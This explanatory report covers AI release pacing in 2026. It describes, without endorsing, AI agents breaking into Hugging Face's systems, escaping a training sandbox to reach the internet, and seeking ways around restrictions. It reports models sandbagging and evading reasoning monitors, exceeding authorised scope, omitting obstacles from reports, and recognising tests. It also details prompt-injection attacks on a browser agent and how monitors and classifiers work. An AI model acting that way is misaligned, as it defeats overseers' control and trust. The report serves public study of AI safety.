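In August 2025 Anthropic opened a browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. Before Anthropic added new safeguards, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic then changed the model's standing instructions, blocked some categories of website and began adding classifiers that look for suspicious instructions. The success rate fell to 11.2%. Both rates are for an autonomous mode that users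 had to choose; otherwise the agent asked before high-risk actions such as purchases.

The software developer Willison called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and struggled to imagine when releasing such an agent would be a good idea. Anthropic agreed that the agent was not ready for everyone, but argued that internal tests could not reproduce the sites people visit or the requests they make. It also noted that other browser agents were already appearing. These arguments don't explain why the testers had to be Max subscribers, so price or server capacity may also have influenced the choice.

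| Date | Who could use it | Attacks in the test | Success without added safeguards | Success with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 prepared cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% for Opus 4.5 | 1.4% for Opus 4.5 |
| August 2026 | All paid plans | Stronger attacks by professional testers | 3.8% for Opus 5 | 0% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Fable 5 |

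When Anthropic made the agent generally available in August 2026, it also stopped requiring approval for every action, according to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. A classifier compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks it if the two don't match. Other programs, called probes, scan web content for likely attacks before the model acts on it.

The three tests differ too much to form a single trend. In the November test, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with its new safeguards. When Anthropic later used the stronger attacks on Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards available in November, 16.7% succeeded, so better attacks made the same model look about twelve times as vulnerable. A result of 0% likewise covers only the attacks the testers thought of.

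### Why a 1% failure rate can justify waiting

When Anthropic expanded the pilot in November, it wrote that a 1% attack success rate still represented "meaningful risk". If an agent visits 100 hostile pages and each attack independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per hostile page | 10 pages | 100 pages | 1,000 pages |
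|---|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 70% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |

The last row uses a figure from mid-2026, when Anthropic put the success rate for Opus 4.8 below 0.08% on an internal test.

Few users would come across 100 hostile pages in a short time, because most pages contain no attack. Real attempts are also not independent, because a model that resists an attack once will probably resist an identical copy, and an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it on thousands of people.

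The number of users matters even without independence, because a small pilot limits the damage while the developer learns which attacks work. If each of the 1,000 pilot users had met one hostile page in autonomous mode, an 11.2% success rate would have meant about 112 successful attacks. With a million users, it would have meant about 112,000. Even a 0.08% success rate would have meant about 800 successful attacks among a million users.

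The harm from a successful attack depends on what the agent can do. An attack on an agent that can only read public pages may waste a few minutes, while the same attack on an agent with access to a bank account could empty the account. In the pilot, Anthropic limited the number of users and also blocked the agent from financial sites.

### A coding agent that stops asking

Claude Code reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. It originally asked permission before every file change and command, but users could turn these requests off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) places it between levels 1 and 4 on its autonomy scale, depending on the mode.

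By April 2026 Anthropic had added auto mode, in which software decides whether the agent may take an action. *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it as a research preview for customers on the Team plan, with larger companies and API users to follow within days. Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without further checks. A classifier checks riskier actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence whether an action is approved. A fast filter checks each action first, and a slower check reviews any that the filter flags.

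This design interrupts users less often but misses more dangerous actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full system blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the fast filter alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but had treated something the user said earlier as permission. For example, a request to clean up some code does not clearly permit overwriting its history.

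*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. The test used 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, which led to 253 actions. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped, partly because edits inside the project never reach the classifier. Ambiguous requests are much harder than ordinary ones, so this result doesn't contradict the 17% figure, but it shows where the system is weakest.

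Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, then worked with Anthropic, attacking auto mode and recommending changes. The share of Apollo's artificial attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. On 14 August 2026 auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Large companies and API customers still had to turn it on, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

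*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says auto mode became the default on every plan with version 2.1.283. In an update on 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps the following week. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. The true success rate could still be about 0.4% if the attempts were independent, and it could be higher because they were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. Willison (2026) said he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation, and he suggested malicious third-party software packages as one attack to consider.

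### OpenAI limits its own agents

OpenAI has also restricted its own staff's access to new functions. In 2026 some staff were using a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model sometimes kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behavior, so the company paused access.

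When an agent works on a long task, each step can look acceptable even though the steps together lead to something the user would never approve. A classifier that checks one action at a time can miss this. OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole sequence and can pause the session so the user can review it.

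OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited internal access and, in the several weeks from then to 20 July, saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

That month OpenAI also learned that agents in one of its tests had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In its research clusters, it responded by stopping work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then let individual projects resume after review. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that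 a serious alert is false.

On 20 September an agent in training reached the public internet from an environment that should have prevented it. OpenAI stopped that training run and later decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that before resuming, the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and its testers had to attack the system again. OpenAI also abandoned further training of the model involved.

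The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had used teams of agents to look for other ways out of the training environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that they found weaknesses in almost every remaining service that connected it to the outside. The company now trains its frontier models with no internet access and intends to keep doing so until it has adequate safeguards.

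These pauses are stronger evidence of a safety motive than most delayed releases, because OpenAI slowed its own research and gained no sales by doing so. It was also under outside pressure. Condon (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that lawmakers and technical experts were asking developers to slow down. OpenAI told him that it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems emerged.

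The September pause also had clearer conditions for ending than the GPT-2 delay, but outsiders can't fully check whether OpenAI met them. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers said they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

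### The case for releasing functions sooner

Delaying auto mode would have left many programmers with permission requests that they barely read. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of them. Most were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone isn't proof of carelessness. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers also caught fewer as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

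The testers worked in an artificial environment, and people might be more careful with their own code, but the gap is large enough to make human approval a poor default for routine commands. Users pay attention to some questions, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. A harness could therefore ask for approval of the whole plan and leave routine steps to the classifier.

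Users also started a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that skips all permission checks. Auto mode adds a safeguard for these users, and a longer delay would have kept it from them.

Approval requests also reduce how much useful work agents do, because an agent that stops to ask can't finish a task overnight. The robotics company Nuro runs agents through the night and reviews their finished work in the morning. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer says that tasks spanning several code repositories used to stall while the agent waited for access to folders. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submitted about 25% more code changes for review. Some of that difference may be because the most active programmers adopted it first, and more changes do not necessarily mean better software.

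Other people can build a function that a developer withholds. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, already has its own automatic review mode, and anyone with API access can connect a hosted model to a browser. *Mingbird* (2026) describes an independent harness that lets small open models, including some with only two to four billion parameters, complete real tasks on a Windows computer.

If a developer delays a browser agent for long, keen users could switch to independent harnesses, which may lack the probes and classifiers that a large developer would add. But most people won't find, install and configure such software, so the delay mainly protects ordinary users, who are also the least likely to notice that their agent has received new instructions from a web page.

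## How are the strongest models held back, and who gets them first?

A developer that delays a browser agent still sells the model behind it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also delayed whole frontier models, citing safety in the four cases below.

| Decision | Stated reason | Evidence the developer offered | Who had access meanwhile | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview | People could use it to attack software | Vulnerabilities the model had found | Anthropic's staff, then selected organisations from April | About four months, February to June | Fable for the public, Mythos for vetted users |
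| OpenAI slows GPT-6 Astra | "Critical" hacking ability | Benchmarks, and working attacks on a browser and an operating system | OpenAI, under stricter controls | 27 days, 7 August to 3 September | General release with the strongest cyber functions restricted |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model went beyond what users had authorised | A short description of internal test results | No customers, who kept GPT-6 Astra | Permanent so far | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it seven weeks later |
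| Anthropic pauses some releases and delays training its next model | Safeguards and security need to improve first | Numbers of staff moved and faults repaired | Customers kept the models already on sale | At least six weeks for training, no end date for releases | In force when announced on 30 November |

The US government also limited access to some models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-5.6* that only people the White House had approved could use the preview of that OpenAI model. In the four cases in the table, the developers made the decision themselves.

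### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 without offering it to the public. It said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that would have let an attacker crash a machine remotely. An attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws, and a software company may need months to fix a flaw and get the fix onto users' machines.

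Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

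Outsiders could check little of the evidence in April. Anthropic said more than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unrepaired, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. This is a good reason for secrecy, but it meant the public had to trust the company and its partners. Evidence of this kind gets easier to check over time, because developers can publish flaws after repairing them.

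Starting with large companies made sense because one repair by Apple or Microsoft protects hundreds of millions of people. But the Glasswing partners also got to use a stronger model than their smaller competitors could buy, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic. Hospitals and small software firms benefited from safer browsers and operating systems, but they could not use Mythos Preview to check software they had written. The donations and the later expansion only partly solved this problem.

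Some people outside the selected organisations still gained access to the model. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview without permission, through an outside contractor's systems. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the group had got into its own systems. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking. Anthropic could cut off access because it still held the weights, but every organisation that joins a programme like Glasswing adds employees and contractors whose accounts an intruder might use.

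Anthropic had the model well before its partners did. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the total delay at four months. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, he counted from February to June and said the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". No outside organisation had official access for roughly half that time. The April and June dates are public, but only Anthropic knows whether the model was ready to sell in February, and a lack of computing power could also have delayed its sale.

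### One model, two products

In June Anthropic began selling a model of this class to the public by offering it in two versions. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked or limited it in risky areas such as hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, also share an underlying model.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 should perform almost equally well on ordinary work. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Anthropic gives cybersecurity scores only for Mythos, so its comparison doesn't show how much hacking ability the safeguards remove.

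Anthropic's figures also include Claude Opus 5.5, which went on general sale in September, with its safeguards switched off.

| Test | Mythos 5.1, for vetted users | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.2, for vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
| Finding known vulnerabilities again | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that attach to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

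Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 did better on all three tests than Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to a small set of vetted organisations. Anyone can pay to use Opus 5.5, but ordinary customers get it with the safeguards on. Anthropic is therefore mainly restricting who can use its models without safeguards, and the public's protection depends on how well the safeguards work. Someone who stole the weights of Opus 5.5 could remove the safeguards, so a developer that sells its models this way needs to guard the weights especially well.

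Offering two versions has a large advantage over withholding the whole model. Most people want help with writing, research or programming, and they can get it without waiting for every software company to fix its products. Vetted defenders can keep looking for flaws in the meantime. If the safeguards hold, only people who need the risky abilities but cannot get approval lose much.

### Vetting, classifiers and fallback

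Tiered access gives different users of the same model different permissions. The developer first checks who an applicant is and why it needs a restricted ability. Anthropic has one verification programme for security teams and another for life scientists. A security team can apply to use Mythos 5.2 or the advanced cyber abilities of more widely available models such as Opus 5.5.

Approved users still face limits. In the safety documentation for its GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI wrote that trusted access applies only to the approved field and use. Approval to test software for flaws, for example, does not cover help with dangerous biology. OpenAI also wrote that it continues to monitor approved users and restrict the riskiest help.

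Software then checks what each user does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company monitors models in its own research with a fast check followed by slower ones, much as in Claude Code's auto mode. Small classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. This saves money, but the slower, better checks can't catch an attack that the fast one misses.

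When a classifier flags a request, the service can refuse it, stop the task or ask the user to review the next action. It can also pass the request to a weaker model that has less of the dangerous skill. As with the detector for GPT-2's text, a low error rate can still mean many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are attempted attacks, and a classifier catches 90 of them but flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 5,000 harmless requests, or roughly 55 for every attack it caught.

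Those 5,000 users would get nothing if the service refused their requests, but most would still get a useful answer with fallback, so the developer could use a more sensitive classifier. The attacker would get an answer too, so the weaker model has to be safe enough for attackers to use. Users also need to know when the service has switched models. Otherwise, a programmer might blame the stronger model for a poor answer, or trust a security review without realizing that the weaker model did it.

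Monitoring reduces customers' privacy because, by default, customers of Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. This is a problem for an organisation that has promised its clients that no outside company will store their records. Anthropic plans a system that stores prompts and answers on the customer's own infrastructure and runs the automated checks there. Until that is available, eligible security customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic stores nothing can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2.

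Tiered access is worst for capable people who do not fit the programme. Anthropic describes its vetted users mainly as organisations and teams, so a volunteer who looks for flaws independently may find it hard to qualify, but a criminal group could register a plausible security company and apply. Developers can reduce both problems with more reviewers and clearer criteria, but applying will always take time, and a defender who has just discovered an attack may be unable to wait.

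### GPT-6 Astra's 27 days

On 7 August OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, which it was still developing, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI slowed some of the model's training as well as its release, and from that day it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including in internal work. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

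By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions. It can find unknown vulnerabilities in many well-protected real systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

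Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public between June and August, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text. During the test, it also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had known about.

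Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's isolated environment and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

Working attacks are stronger evidence of danger than a benchmark score, because they show what the model can do to real software. OpenAI said it was reporting the two unknown vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers, who could confirm them. But "Path to Astra" doesn't name the browser or the operating system in the expert tests, so outsiders can't repeat the tests from that account. They can still be fairly confident that Astra is dangerous without safeguards, since OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a finding that delayed its product. They have less reason to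 trust OpenAI's claim that the safeguards were good enough for release, because that claim allowed the company to start selling Astra.

OpenAI's main evidence on misuse came from testing its models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its rules. Astra refused 91.5% of these cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got through. An attacker can keep trying, so OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky more broadly for cyber abuse and gives them a model that refuses more.

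The company also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user directing it. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test with very difficult tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Two days later, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave rates of 48% for Sol and again 0% for Astra.

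The 0% result is encouraging, but other tests made it harder to interpret. On the day of the release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI stressed that this happened mainly when it instructed the model to hide something. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. Still, monitors that read a model's reasoning are one of the safeguards that justified the release, and Astra is better at evading them than its predecessor.

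OpenAI released Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations and promised it to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers and API users over the following days. It gave the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers first and planned to extend access to other defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for security work.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and even long tasks that seemed unrelated to security. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but in the API the task stops. This would disrupt an engineer running hundreds of automated jobs more than someone chatting with the model. OpenAI promised to reduce unnecessary interruptions but gave no target for how often they should occur.

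OpenAI also argued that the safeguards its released products had in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the company had switched these safeguards off for testing. The argument supports releasing a model with safeguards, but it also means a model can be more dangerous inside the company than after release.

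### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

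Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. Suppose an agent has to update a report but lacks permission to open the folder containing the figures it needs. A lazy agent gives up immediately, even if the same figures are in a source it is allowed to use. An overeager one finds a password in an old message and opens the folder anyway. Training that rewards an agent for finishing tasks can make it less lazy but more overeager. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

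This reason is more convincing than a general statement about risk, because OpenAI named a specific fault that would also have put off customers. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions and describes its work badly, so safety and quality are hard to separate here. OpenAI also gave up less than a company withholding its first strong model would, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. While it held the newer model back, the company was still expanding what its released model could do. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) updated the safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on the model.

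OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Instead, it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) links the gap of nearly two months to work on stronger safeguards. Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users got both models on the first day, according to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026). OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

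It is less clear that the new model met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed. In a commentary that quotes the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* gives several of OpenAI's findings:

- Both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.
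- Their resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, so OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.
- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test.
- It was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

The first finding matters most, because poor reporting to users was one of OpenAI's two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra may report its work better than GPT-6.1 Astra did, but on this point it was worse than the model already on sale. Jain described the bar without numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether the new model passed it or OpenAI accepted a weakness in exchange for other improvements.

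Outside evaluators also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, with mixed results. The UK AI Security Institute considered it among the best models in cybersecurity, while the security company Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. In biology, Sequitur Research found large improvements, but SecureBio found some scores higher and others lower. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately did badly on some, though differences between the tests could also explain the mixed results. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour during the test is also weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

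GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that reached the High level for AI self-improvement, which measures how well a model can help build better AI. In response, the company strengthened its monitoring and tightened access to the least restricted version. At launch, it planned to reduce cyber refusals only for a smaller, separately approved group called Daybreak Red. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the stricter safeguards might hinder some vulnerability research and security testing. Defenders outside Daybreak Red could therefore pay less for a better model but might get less help from it with their work.

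The day after the launch, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new procedures, including safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it is released to customers. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The procedures let more people inside OpenAI object to a release, but no one outside the company gains the power to stop it.

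### Anthropic's pause of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a complete stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He argued for slowing down enough to develop it safely, and announced three delays at Anthropic.

| What Anthropic is delaying | For how long | What ends the delay | What continues |
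|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next frontier model, the first and largest stage of training | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security | Smaller-scale research |
| General release of some frontier models | No date given | Better systems for detecting and preventing misuse | Sale of models already released |
| Use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | 14 days after training | The 14 days pass | Safety, security and alignment work |

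Pausing releases keeps an existing model away from people who might misuse it, while delaying pretraining gives Anthropic time to protect a future model's weights against theft and improve how it aligns that model. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

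The release pause seems to cover models newer than Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released three weeks before it. Fable 5.2 was already on sale when Amodei published the essay, and Mythos 5.2 was available only to vetted users, so neither was a new general release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause on the general release of "new advanced" models and notes that Anthropic had recently updated Fable and Mythos. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic had put off the general release of "some" frontier models, which fits the dates better.

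The press accounts do not name those models. Anthropic may already have been holding one back when it released Fable 5.2, since Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially. Outsiders knew that Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview and what it could reportedly do. Without the same information about the unnamed models, they can't judge how dangerous those models are or whether a competitor already sells something similar.

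The conditions for ending the delays are also loose. Anthropic will stop withholding the models when its safeguards against misuse are good enough, but the accounts give no test result that defines this. Amodei said he could extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. A fixed date alone would be worse, because a company could wait six weeks and start training without improving anything. But publishing the criteria in advance would make it harder for a company to lower them in January.

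Anthropic did report some of the work it was doing. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, after dozens had already moved. It had also repaired over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. These figures are better evidence of effort than of safety, because they don't show how many of the repaired issues were serious or how many others remain.

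Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The post also points out that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay. In its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote on 26 October that it had recently postponed pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic therefore made the decision at least five weeks before the essay, which came out 11 days after the company's shares began trading.

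The earlier filing is the best public evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. According to the filing, safety measures could reduce revenue and let competitors gain ground. The filing does not confirm that training would otherwise have begun in November, or that safety was the only reason to wait.

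### The developer's own staff

A developer's staff normally get a model before the public does. At OpenAI, a model moves from research to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and then to customers. This order makes sense because employees can report faults directly to the people who trained the model, and the developer can monitor employees more closely than millions of customers. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools.

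But employees may also use a withheld model to build the next one. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI. METR's researchers believed that help from AI accounted for much of the speedup. If so, a delay that applies only to customers can extend the developer's lead, while outsiders know less about the best models in use.

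Anthropic's 14-day rule addresses this directly, although two weeks is short. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic's rule also depends on separating work that makes models safer from work that makes them more capable, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic makes that distinction itself. Some work does both. When engineers fix a training task so that a model can't cheat on it, the next model will probably be more honest and better at the task.

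Independent evaluators inside the company could check such decisions. Amodei promised in September to give them access similar to an employee's, and he writes that Anthropic has since begun working with them. Mowshowitz praised the promise but argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the leading companies have withheld full access from evaluators to protect their own intellectual property.

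## What does waiting cost a developer, and when does it pay?

A developer that holds back a finished model still pays for the computers that could be running it. Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. One group of contracts with SpaceXAI will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which the company expects in December 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*).

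### Sales, customers and feedback

*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors new models drive customer use and therefore revenue. The company also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier.

Customers keep paying for older models during a delay, so a developer loses only part of its sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. If we assume, for illustration, that a new model would have raised sales by 10%, holding it back for six weeks would cost about $770 million. Anthropic could absorb that loss, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, but a start-up might not survive a loss of the same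 proportion.

A developer that postpones training, as Anthropic did in November, loses no sales until the model would have gone on sale. Other work during the delay can reduce the loss. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei said smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it.

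Customers may also switch to a competitor. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, estimates that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months, while the cost of switching lasts longer. Companies have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software, and would have to rebuild part of those systems to replace it. A short delay is therefore more likely to lose a developer new customers than established ones.

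Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did lose ground in the third quarter, when its revenue grew "only" 45% over three months. He blames unpopular versions of Claude Opus, strong competition from GPT-6 Astra, and the data-retention rules introduced with Fable. Astra can have had little effect, since it came out less than four weeks before the quarter ended. Safeguards like the data rules can reduce sales even after a model is released.

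Google's experience shows how a delay can hurt a developer's reputation without greatly harming its business. In July 2026 it still had not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, while OpenAI and Anthropic had new top models on sale. 凤凰网's *Gemini，谁啊？* (2026), citing Business Insider, reports that an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James thought the delay had made outsiders see Google as a chaser rather than a leader. Meta's head of AI asked on X, "Gemini, who?" But Google's search, YouTube and cloud businesses were still growing strongly. Anthropic has no comparable business to rely on if its models fall behind.

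A developer that waits also misses what it could learn from real use. Cursor improves its models by training them on users' reactions, and Anthropic opened its browser agent to 1,000 people partly because internal tests could not reproduce real websites. Wang and Soni report Anthropic's warning that a deployed model may have unexpected abilities that nobody discovers until they have caused serious incidents. That is a reason to let a few outsiders use a model early, but not to give it to everyone, because an undiscovered ability can do more harm in a larger release.

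### Staff and investors

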